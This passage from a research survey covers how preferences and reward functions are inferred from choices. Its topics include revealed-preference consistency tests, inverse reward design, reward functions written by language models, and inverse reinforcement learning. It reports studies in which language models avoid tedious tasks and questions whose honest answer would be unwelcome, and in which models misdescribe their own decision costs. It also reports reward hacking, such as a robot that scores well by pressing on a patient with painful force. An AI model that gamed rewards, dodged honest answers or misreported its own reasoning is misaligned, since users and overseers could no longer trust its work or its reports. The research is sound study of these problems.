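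Younger, richer and more educated participants were more consistent. When the person responsible for a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency, the household had 15–19% more wealth on average, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the scores also reflect something about how people make decisions outside the experiment.

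### What a consistent record leaves open

Suppose a participant in that experiment misunderstood the instructions and thought that only the blue account could pay out. If he put every point into it in every round, his CCEI would be a perfect 1, because his choices maximise the number of blue points. But his real aim was to earn money, and he unknowingly took a large risk. Choi and colleagues similarly note that people who cope with a difficult problem by following a simple rule may be consistent, but their choices may not reveal their true preferences.

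Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks involving risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in each, where 1 means perfect consistency. People scored lower in comparable experiments. Andrews cautions that each task had only two goods and fairly few budgets. He proposes testing AI systems on much richer sets of choices, which are easy to generate, and penalising inconsistency during training. But he stresses that "coherence is not enough", since a perfectly coherent system could still have a terrible objective.

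Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of choices in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They gave 20 language models pairs of tasks, such as two questions to answer or two pieces of professional work, and had each model choose one and start doing it. They measured how often the choices formed a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A, and found that more capable models had fewer cycles.

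Some of the models' consistent preferences are hard to trace to what developers rewarded. More capable models favoured the shorter version of a task more strongly when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, even though developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. An observer who inferred the developers' intent from these choices would probably conclude that they wanted an assistant that avoids tedious work and unwelcome answers.

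### From testing to recovering a preference

Observing more choices can rule out more of the preferences that fit the earlier ones. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) consider a person who answers a growing list of questions, each offering two options. After each answer, an observer picks any preference that fits all the answers so far. The paper proves that, under three main conditions, these preferences converge to one underlying preference, however the observer picks among those that fit.

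- The questions have to cover the whole range. The options must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the person must eventually compare every pair of those that appear.
- The preferences must have no broad regions of indifference. Formally, whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options very close to x and y for which the preference is strict. Without this condition, complete indifference would fit any record.
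- The set of preferences that the observer considers must be closed, which means that it contains the limit of any sequence of preferences within it that converges.

The closedness condition limits the range of preferences the observer can consider. Suppose the options are numbers from 0 to 1, the person always prefers the larger number, and no question ever includes exactly 0. After any finite number of questions, the answers also fit a V-shaped utility function that falls steeply from 1 at zero to 0 at a number smaller than any in the questions, then rises steadily back to 1. The observer can keep moving the bottom of the V closer to zero as smaller numbers come up. The resulting preferences converge to one in which zero is exactly as good as every other number, even though the person considers it the worst.

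Chambers and colleagues show that something similar can happen whatever the true preference is, if the observer considers every preference without broad indifference. The fitted preferences always match the answers so far, but they converge to indifference between everything. To rule this out, the observer needs to know something about the aim in advance. For example, it is enough to know that a person values consumption at each date, discounts it by a factor that isn't too close to zero, and gains a bounded, positive amount from each extra unit.

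The observer can still estimate the person's preference when the person makes mistakes, provided the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one in every question. The estimate is the preference that contradicts the fewest answers, which resembles discarding as few choices as possible to satisfy GARP. With randomly drawn questions and a suitable set of preferences, it converges to the true preference. The observer doesn't need to know how often the person errs or which questions are hardest.

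If the set of preferences is also not too rich, the number of questions needed to get within a distance η of the truth with probability 1 − δ grows at most in proportion to:

(1 / r(η)²) × ln(1/δ)

Here r(η) is the smallest gap between how often the person's answers agree with the true preference and how often they agree with a preference at least η away from it. A larger gap makes the two preferences easier to tell apart. If the gap halves, the bound on the number of questions rises fourfold, as with the averages in the previous section.

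An observer can know how someone ranks the options and still not know their utility function. If u represents a preference, so does u/k for any positive k. As k grows, u/k shrinks towards zero everywhere, and a utility of zero everywhere represents total indifference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering Utility* that an observer can go wrong in this way even if theory guarantees that the utility function is essentially unique. They prove that utility is recoverable for many standard models of choice under uncertainty if the payoffs are money and the person always prefers an option that pays more in every circumstance. An observer can then separately estimate what the person believes and how much they value each amount of money. This also works with noisy choices, as long as the person is more likely to choose the better option than the other by at least some fixed margin.

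### Why noisy choices need another assumption

These results assume that people usually choose what they prefer, which choices alone can't confirm. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, start from the known result that an observer can't infer anything about preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the noise. They let the utility of each option vary between occasions and define a person's preference by each option's average utility.

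In their example, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery with a one-in-twenty chance of paying 20. Her attitude to risk varies, and she picks the safe payment 60% of the time. An observer who assumes symmetric noise, as the logit model does, concludes that she prefers the safe payment. But the lottery's utility is about 0.05 higher for her on average, because its advantage reaches 2.31 when she favours it, while the safe payment's advantage never exceeds 0.83.

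It is debatable whether the average is what she really prefers, because the average depends on the scale chosen for utility, which here gives the safe payment a utility of 1 whatever her attitude to risk. One could reasonably say instead that she prefers whatever she picks most often. But then "she usually picks what she prefers" is true by definition and no longer guarantees that her choices show which option is better for her overall.

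Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can replace the assumption about noise. Psychologists have found in many settings that people choose faster when the difference between the options is larger. Suppose someone picks x over y with probability p. Let F_x(t) be the fraction of her x choices that she makes within time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. If choices do get faster as the difference in utility grows, she prefers x whenever:

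p × F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_y(t) for every t

The left side is how often she has chosen x by time t, and the right side is how often she has chosen y by then. So she must have chosen x at least as often as y by every possible deadline, as well as at the end.

In the lottery example, she chooses fastest when the differences are largest, and the largest differences all favour the lottery. The lottery is therefore ahead at first, and the safe payment overtakes it later. Neither option meets the condition, so the observer draws no conclusion and avoids the mistake.

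The condition is conservative, but it still recovers every preference correctly under the usual assumptions, where choices come from a logit model or any other model with symmetric noise and this link between utility and speed.

Response times can reveal a person's preference between options she has never compared. Suppose she picks z over x 80% of the time, and z over y equally often. If the noise is symmetric, the observer can compare the 25th percentiles of her response times when she picks z. (In general, the percentile to use is (1 − p)/p, where p is the fraction of the time she picks z.) If this time is longer when the alternative is x, then x is closer to z in utility than y is, so she prefers x to y.

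The method would fail if people made quick, impulsive errors, because it would treat those errors as signs of a strong preference. It also requires many timed choices between the same two options, so it is probably more useful for raters than for someone who writes a reward function once.

### When an AI makes the choices

People increasingly have AI systems choose for them, so an observer may see the system's choices instead of the person's. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models these choices as a mixture. With probability α, which he calls compliance, the AI chooses as the person would. Otherwise it follows a preference of its own. If u is the person's utility and v is the AI's, the probability that the AI picks x from a menu is:

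α × u(x) / (sum of u over the menu) + (1 − α) × v(x) / (sum of v over the menu)

Both parts have the form of the logit model, in which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. A mixture of two different preferences usually breaks this rule, and the way it does so reveals α. In Suleymanov's example, the observer sees both the person's choices and the AI's:

| | x, y and z all available | Only x and y available |
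|---|---|---|
| Person | x 1/2, y 1/3, z 1/6 | x 3/5, y 2/5 |
| AI choosing for the person | x 1/3, y 1/3, z 1/3 | x 7/15, y 8/15 |

The person's odds of x against y are 3 to 2 either way. The AI's change from 1 to 1 to 7 to 8 when z is unavailable. To measure the change, Suleymanov multiplies its probability of x from the full menu by its probability of y from the pair, then subtracts the product with x and y swapped:

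1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45

He then makes the same comparison between the AI and the person, taking the full-menu probabilities from one and the pair probabilities from the other, and adds up the results for both directions:

(1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5) + (1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15) = 2/45

Compliance is the ratio of the two results, so α is 1/2. Subtracting the person's half of the mixture shows that the AI on its own would pick x, y and z with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so it ranks them in the opposite order to the person.

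An observer can't always infer an AI's own preferences from its choices. If the AI's choices match a person's exactly, the AI may share the person's preferences, or it may have quite different ones but comply fully with the person's. A small drop in compliance would be harmless in the first case but could be very harmful in the second. If the observer sees only the AI's choices, and there are at least four options, they can usually recover both sets of preferences but can't tell which set belongs to the person.

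The method also assumes that each preference follows the logit rule. If a person's own odds change with the menu, for example because two options are nearly identical, an observer could mistake the change for a hidden aim in the AI.

The AI might also misunderstand what it is choosing from. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) assume only that if one menu contains another, the AI's interpretation of the larger menu contains its interpretation of the smaller one. Suppose the AI picks y from a small menu and x from a larger menu that contains the small one. It must have considered y both times, so it prefers x to y. If the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle, some stable preference explains all the AI's choices, even if it misread the menus.

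But that preference is usually not unique, and an AI's recommendations can all agree with a person's preferences even if its own are different. The observer can identify both the preference and the interpretation under a stronger condition: the AI's reading of one menu contains its reading of another only when the first menu contains the second. Menus with a single option then show how the AI reads each option. For example, if it picks y when offered only x, it is reading x as y.

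In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. For each patient, the model gave the probability of a disease and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The probabilities are necessary because the same decision can reflect different beliefs or different priorities, as with the emergency doctor in the previous section.

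Yamin and colleagues then used a logit model to find the relative penalties for false positives, false negatives and deferrals that best explained each model's decisions. They also asked each model what penalties it was using. The table shows how often a model's decisions were best given its beliefs and each set of penalties. For the last column, they told the model the true probability of disease and fitted the penalties again.

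| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when told the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The models described their own behavior poorly, and people can have a similar problem. In the lottery experiment in the previous section, Ellis and Huang found that participants who chose to guide the AI with their written prompt believed, on average, that the prompt worked better than their past choices, when the opposite was true.

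The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. Some of the consistency was also too easy to achieve, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, which fits any cost function that assigns deferral a low enough cost. We can learn very little from such a record about how a model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm.

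Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use and fitted the costs again. The fitted costs usually moved towards the requested ones, but they often stopped short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 25% with minimal reasoning, and more often for DeepSeek-R1. The predicted benefit of fully adopting the requested costs correlated at 0.56 with the actual benefit. When the prediction used the costs the models actually adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. So the fitted costs described the models' behaviour fairly well, and much of the shortfall arose because the models didn't fully follow the instructions.

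Giving the models the true probabilities changed the fitted costs as well as the models' beliefs, though it should have changed only the beliefs. The models also became much less likely to defer. A cost function that fits a model's decisions under one prompt can therefore predict its decisions poorly under another, even for the same patients.

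## Combining reward functions written for separate situations

Writing a reward function is also a choice, so an observer can interpret it in much the same way as a booking. Suppose someone is building a flight-booking tool and has to set w, the dollar value of an hour. He tries 0.5 on the four flights from the traveller's first booking. The tool picks ($2, 5 h), which is the flight he wanted, so he keeps 0.5. Any value between 0.25 and 1.33 would have given the same result.

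He then tests the tool on a choice between ($4, 3 h) and ($2, 5 h), where he wants the faster flight. That takes a value above 1, and he writes 2.5. Neither number works in both situations. Their average, 1.5, doesn't either, because it picks ($6, 2 h) from the first four flights. But an observer who looks at which flight each number led to in the situation it was written for can conclude that w is between 1 and 1.33, the same range that the traveller's first two bookings gave.

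### Treating a reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this idea in 2017 as inverse reward design. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour that earns a higher true reward in the environment where the designer tests it.

They take the true reward to be a weighted sum of features, such as a flight's price and duration. Let θ be one possible list of true weights. Let φ(r) be the average total of each feature when the system pursues proxy r in the training environment. The true value of that behaviour is θ·φ(r), which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results. The probability that the designer writes r is then:

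P(r | θ) = exp(β × θ·φ(r)) / Z(θ)

Here Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β × θ·φ(q)) over every proxy q that the designer could have written. This is the noisy-choice model again, except that the options are reward functions and each is worth as much as the behaviour it produces. Bayes' rule gives the observer's new belief:

P(θ | r) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β × θ·φ(r)) / Z(θ)

The normalising constant Z(θ) matters because some candidate rewards give everything a high value. Suppose the proxy leads the tool to one of two flights. One candidate values that flight at 1 and the other flight at 0, while a second candidate values both at 10. With β at 1 and no Z(θ), the second candidate would look about 8,000 times as likely as the first, although it gives the designer no reason to prefer either flight. Dividing by Z(θ) corrects this. If half of the possible proxies lead to each flight, the first candidate becomes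 about 1.5 times as likely as the second.

Z(θ) is very hard to calculate because there may be infinitely many possible proxies, and finding the behaviour that each one produces means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One adds up the terms for a random sample of proxies. The other computes how the system would behave under the written reward, treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. An observer who trusts the designer more therefore acts as if they had seen more demonstrations. The second approximation also shows that the observer in this approach uses only the behaviour that the written reward produced and ignores the reward's numbers.

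### Planning when the reward is uncertain

The main experiments used a grid called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass, and tests a reward function on maps of grass and dirt. The robot then has to cross a map where 5% of the squares are lava, which the designer forgot about.

A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava. Under inverse reward design, every possible weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the observer's belief about that weight doesn't change. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless or dangerous, and the robot's caution has to come from how it plans.

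Maximising the expected reward wouldn't make it cautious, because that is the same as planning with the average of all the candidate rewards. Instead, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of candidates θ₁, θ₂, … from the observer's belief and chose the plan with the best worst case:

choose the plan that maximises the minimum of θᵢ·φ(plan) over all i

This rule needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can change the worst case even though it doesn't change which plan is best under any single reward. For example, if one action's features are all set to zero, its worst case is zero, and the robot will take that action unless the alternative is better under every candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and found that the average behaviour in training worked best. It makes the robot fall back on something familiar when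 it is unsure. They expected the best reference point to vary from case to case.

The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. It also handled a form of reward hacking in which two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some squares on the new map. The designer's reward relied on one sensor, but relying on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

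Results were worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the robot's inference started from the wrong label.

The robot's caution would also make it avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a more recent method that is cautious in a similar way. It trains a system against the whole set of plausible proxies, meaning those that correlate well enough with the true reward.

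### How experts write reward functions

Marklund and colleagues instead assume that, given the true reward, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment in which the system acts. That would suit a designer who writes down a reward function and never tests it, whereas inverse reward design suits one who keeps adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks right.

Most experts seem to design reward functions by trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that trial and error was also used in all eight publications whose authors described their process.

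Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts write reward functions for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and it became thirsty at random. The experts assigned a reward to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and could win a bonus if their agent did well.

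Of the 30 experts, 25 submitted a reward function that was valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 submitted one that was valid when the two were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues point out that this supports the main idea of inverse reward design, because a reward function that works in one layout may not express what the designer wants in another.

However, many of the mistakes had the same cause. Most of the experts (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and picked numbers to match, without considering how rewards add up over time. For example, one expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking looks sensible, but the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step.

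Inverse reward design treats a designer's errors as independent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list among its limitations. If a designer misranks states the same way every time, more reward functions from that person will help less than that assumption implies.

The observer also needs to know how the system learned. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors, which control how much later rewards count. One reward function led to about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. Rankings under different discount factors were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. So a designer may keep a reward function because it worked with one algorithm, and an observer who assumes a different algorithm will be wrong about what behaviour the designer saw and approved.

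Published work often leaves these details out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten papers in detail and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. The missing details had to be requested by correspondence.

### One reward function for each environment

Designers usually look for a single reward function that works in all their test environments. This can be frustrating, because a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment may break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward function for each environment instead, as in the flight example. If the designer writes r₁ for environment M₁, r₂ for M₂ and so on, the combined belief is:

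P(θ | r₁, …, r_N) ∝ P(θ) × P(r₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(r_N | θ, M_N)

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the proxies are independent given the true reward. The designer must base each proxy on what they want and on the current environment, not on what they wrote before. A designer who starts from their previous settings each time, or always forgets the same feature, breaks this assumption. The combined belief is then too confident, for the same reason that averaging removes less error when errors are correlated.

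Ratner and colleagues tested the method in two studies. In the first, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the reward for each type of terrain in five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people set the weights for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone wrote both separate rewards and a single joint reward.

On average across the two studies, designing rewards separately took 51.4% less time than designing them jointly. The combined result also had 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the amount of true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward. Participants found the separate process much easier. In the grid worlds, their average rating for ease and speed was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for the joint process.

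Some of this advantage might have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the joint rewards. This reduced the joint rewards' regret in the grid worlds, but separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

In principle, one reward function that works everywhere is just as informative as several that each work in one place. If the designer of the booking tool had found 1.2, which works in both situations, an observer would again have concluded that w is between 1 and 1.33. So separate rewards probably help because people make fewer mistakes when each problem is easier.

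Three more experiments, with 80 participants each, are consistent with this explanation. Writing separate rewards took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret on average, but the size of the advantage depended on the environments.

- **Features in each environment.** Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two, the trade-off was trivial, and with all five, participants had to think about every weight anyway. In both cases the two methods did about equally well. The pattern was clearest in the ratings of ease. The differences in time and regret were too small to survive a strict correction for multiple comparisons.
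- **Reward functions that work in each environment.** Participants were faster when many reward functions produced the right behaviour, and separate rewards then reduced regret significantly. When few worked, the task was harder and the reduction in regret was no longer significant. But regret was lower overall in these harder environments, because a reward function that succeeds there rules out more alternatives.
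- **Number of environments.** With three, five, seven or nine environments, separate rewards led to less regret and were easier to write. They saved a significant amount of time only with five.

These studies don't show whether designers have a stable aim of their own. Ratner and colleagues needed a known true reward to measure regret, so they chose one themselves, showed participants the path it produced, and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. The aim was therefore the same in every environment, and the experiments tested only how well people could translate it into weights. In practice, someone designing a household robot might want it to be more careful around vases after seeing it pass close to one.

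The set-up resembles some real work, since designers often write rewards for somebody else. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), for example, studies practitioners who must choose between reward functions to satisfy another person's preferences, such as a domain expert's. But in these cases the intent to be inferred is the other person's, and the designer may misunderstand it in the same way in every environment.

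### When reward functions conflict

Multiplying probabilities works well when the observer's model of the designer is roughly right. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider what happens when that model is wrong. In their example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from what she says assigns a high probability to her wanting toast, while one that learns from what she does assigns a high probability to her wanting cake. At least one of these conclusions is wrong. Alice may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

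Suppose the first method gives a probability of 89.9% to toast, 0.1% to cake and 10% to pasta, and the second swaps the figures for toast and cake. If all three were equally likely at first, multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them gives:

| What Alice wants | First method | Second method | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 89.9% | 0.1% | 7.6% |
| Cake | 0.1% | 89.9% | 7.6% |
| Pasta | 10% | 10% | 84.8% |

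The combined answer is a confident prediction of pasta, although neither model gave pasta a high probability. If both models were correct, this would be right, because each would have almost ruled out one of the other two options. But if one is badly wrong, its 0.1% is meaningless, and so is the combined answer.

Averaging the rewards is a simple alternative. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes work from 2024 that averaged the parameters of several learned reward models to smooth out their individual errors. This reduced reward hacking. But an average is still a single reward function, so it hides the disagreement between the sources. As the flight example showed, it can also lead to behaviour that neither source supports.

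Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead want the system to become less certain when its sources conflict. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, produces a spread of possible rewards by repeating these steps:

1. Pick a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours. Each one pursues the first reward function with probability b, and otherwise pursues the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that reproduces the average features of the whole set, and add it to the sample.

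The method mixes behaviours and not the numbers in the reward functions. As a result, the average features produced by any sampled reward are a mixture of those produced by the two original rewards. If the originals lead to behaviour with true values R₁ and R₂, a sampled reward leads to behaviour worth:

αR₁ + (1 − α)R₂, for some α between 0 and 1

Following a sampled reward is never worse than following the worse of the two original rewards, R₁ and R₂. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, no method of combining the two can guarantee more. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, and it helps little if both originals are bad.

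The method also keeps whatever the two rewards agree on. If both lead a household robot to use soap when it washes dishes, every sampled reward does too, and the robot doesn't need to ask about soap. But this is a disadvantage if both designers made the same mistake.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a robot that has some flour. It can make pasta directly, or it can make dough and then turn the dough into either cake or toast. No step can be undone. Both reward functions give 1 point for pasta, but one gives 3 for cake and none for toast, while the other gives 3 for toast and none for cake. The robot tries to preserve its ability to satisfy each reward in the sample.

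Neither reward function leads to pasta, so none of the sampled rewards do either. The robot therefore makes dough and waits to find out whether the person wants cake or toast. This is sensible if one of the two reward functions is right. But if both designers got the 3 wrong, the true reward might give points only for pasta, and the robot has already used up the flour.

A variant of the method allows for this by taking each feature's weight from either reward function. One combination gives nothing for cake or toast and 1 point for pasta, so the robot keeps the flour and makes no progress, even though it would make dough under either original reward function. The number of combinations doubles with each feature whose weights differ, and exceeds a million with 20 such features.

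Which behaviour is better depends on how the reward functions went wrong, and that can't be determined from the reward functions alone. The robot can also be too cautious. In another test, both rewards favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1. A standard method that treats the two weights as noisy measurements of the true one left about a 22% chance that the robot should avoid making cake, so the robot didn't make any.

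All these tests combined only two reward functions, in a very small simulated kitchen and without human designers. They still show that the observer has to decide in advance whether to trust what the designers agree on. The same question arises with many more reward functions.

### Choosing what to ask next

If a robot is waiting for more information out of caution, asking the designer the right question helps. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single written reward with a series of questions. In each one, the designer chooses from a few reward functions.

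In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, Alice is tuning a flight-shopping assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. After she adds a penalty for stops, the assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks she has finished. But she hasn't added a penalty for overnight flights, so the assistant later books one. Ordinary inverse reward design wouldn't reveal her view of overnight flights, because it learns only that the $7 flight was the best available. Mindermann and colleagues would instead ask her to choose between two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but she would choose the daytime flight, which shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

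Comparing imperfect options can therefore reveal much more than a single choice of the best one. A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of four reward functions can give four possible answers, while comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 24 complete rankings. Booth and colleagues' experts tried about four different reward functions each on average, so rejected reward functions may hold a lot of unused evidence.

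Mindermann and colleagues chose each question to maximise the expected information:

information = H(answer) − average H(answer | true reward)

H measures uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answers are hard to predict. The second removes questions that are hard to predict only because the designer would answer almost at random, whatever the true reward was.

The tests used simulated designers and tasks with 20 features. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets of reward functions led to better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and well-chosen sets did better still. But in one test, the true reward depended on products of features while the observer assumed a weighted sum, and the questions made the observer very certain of a reward that performed poorly. The simulated designers' errors also followed the noisy-choice model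 exactly, which real people's errors may not do.

If the training environment contained no overnight flights, no question about Alice's preferences would help, because every reward function would lead to a daytime flight. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) address this with a method that looks for the environment where a new reward function would be most informative about the true reward, and shows that environment to the designer next. The designer then either writes a reward for that environment alone or revises the existing reward to work there as well.

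He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. They compared it with choosing environments at random and with choosing those where other cars and obstacles were closest. With simulated designers, their method found good rewards faster than either. It tended to pick unusual cases where the current reward would fail, without being told to look for failures. One was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward led the car to crash. A rule that picked crowded roads would probably have missed this case.

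He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the way they would like the car to drive. This task was closer to real design than those in Ratner and colleagues' studies, because the experts had to supply the aim as well as the numbers. Rewards written with the new method led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road. However, He and Dragan had no true reward to compare with, and almost everyone wants to avoid collisions, so the results don't show whether the method recovered what each individual expert wanted, or whether the experts wanted the same thing from one environment to the next.

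The method also needs a wide enough range of environments to choose from. If none of the simulated roads include something the car later meets, choosing among them won't expose the problem.

### When language models write the rewards

The versions of inverse reward design described above date from 2017 to 2021 and were tested on small problems, mostly with hand-picked features. Since then, much of the research on reward design has turned to using language models to write reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 published methods into one framework. In most of them, a language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The method then trains a system on each, evaluates the results and gives the language model feedback for the next round.

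In one round of a method called Eureka, a model wrote eight reward functions for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The best led to success 89% of the time and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best one and prompted the model to improve it.

Eureka automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed, and its rewards typically perform far better than those written by people. But the eight reward functions aren't independent evidence about the designer's intent. They all came from the same task description, so anything missing from it could be missing from all of them. The designer has made only a few decisions, mainly what to write in the description and how to measure success. Inverse reward design would treat those decisions as uncertain evidence, whereas Eureka treats the measure of success as correct and searches for a reward that maximises it.

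*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of the methods on simulated robot tasks and tests 30 design choices behind such methods. Only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as summarising the feedback for the language model. Combining a few simple choices produced two new methods that outperformed all six.

Two of the authors then watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task, and whether it had done so as they expected. On simple tasks with a robot arm, their ratings of completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's score. The correlation was only 0.36 on tasks that involved helping a patient and 0.26 on tasks with a humanoid robot. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies scored above 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The authors also wrote two simple programs that scored about as well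 by making the robot hop backwards or rock in place. In the most worrying case, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

The study had only two raters, but that is enough to show that people don't want a robot to scratch an itch that way. The raters agreed less about whether behaviour was natural (correlation 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). Task descriptions usually specify the goal but leave out much of how to achieve it. The authors suspect that stronger methods will widen the gap between a high score and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

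Some of the methods replace the benchmark's score with the judgment of another AI model, which looks at images of the behaviour. This could supply far more feedback than a person has time to give, but the judge can miss whatever the images don't show, such as how hard a robot is pressing. In this study, an AI judge scored videos whose camera angles hid the relevant part of the task, and people noticed the problem only when they watched the videos themselves. Some of the task descriptions were also inaccurate.

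## Narrowing the aim with varied tasks and demonstrators

Designers can also show what they want by performing a task themselves or recording others doing it. A longer recording gives a better estimate of how someone behaves, but even perfect knowledge of their behaviour in one environment leaves many aims possible.

Suppose the traveller divides her time between Rome and Oslo. Each month she either stays where she is or moves to the other city, and a very long record shows that she does each half the time. Perhaps she doesn't care where she lives. But perhaps she enjoys Rome, and moving there has a cost that she gets back when she leaves, like a refundable deposit. These reward functions express the two explanations:

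| | Stay in Rome | Leave Rome | Stay in Oslo | Leave Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She enjoys Rome but pays a deposit | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

If she is impatient and values next month's rewards half as much as this month's, both reward functions predict that she moves half the time. Under the deposit explanation, leaving Rome earns her 1 more this month than staying does. But starting next month in Rome is worth 2 more than starting it in Oslo, because of the month's enjoyment and the deposit. She values that difference at 1 now, which cancels the gain from leaving.

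Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general rule, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had proved a year earlier. It applies to a demonstrator who follows the noisy-choice model and takes future rewards into account. Let π(a|s) be the probability that she takes action a in state s, and let γ be her discount factor, which is 0.5 for the impatient traveller. Let v(s) be how good it is for her to be in state s, counting everything that follows. The reward is then:

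r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

This follows from rearranging the noisy-choice model. The logarithm of an action's probability is β times the difference between the action's long-run value and v(s). The action's long-run value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

An observer can choose any number for v in each state, and the formula gives a reward function under which the demonstrator would behave exactly as she did. Setting v to 0 for both cities gives the first row of the table, and raising it to 2 for Rome gives the second row, apart from a constant that never affects behaviour.

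*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a better estimator cannot fix this, because reward functions that lead to the same behaviour also produce the same data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the rewards for events that never happen cannot be identified either. This doesn't matter if the system only has to copy the traveller in the same two cities, but it does in a new environment, where the reward functions may lead to different behaviour.

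### How a second demonstrator helps

Suppose a second traveller has the same reward function but values next month's rewards at 90% of this month's. If neither traveller cares which city she lives in, the second will also move half the time. But if both enjoy Rome and β is 1, the second will stay in Rome 69% of the time and leave Oslo 69% of the time, because enjoying Rome matters more to a patient person than getting the deposit back early. Her behaviour therefore shows which explanation is right.

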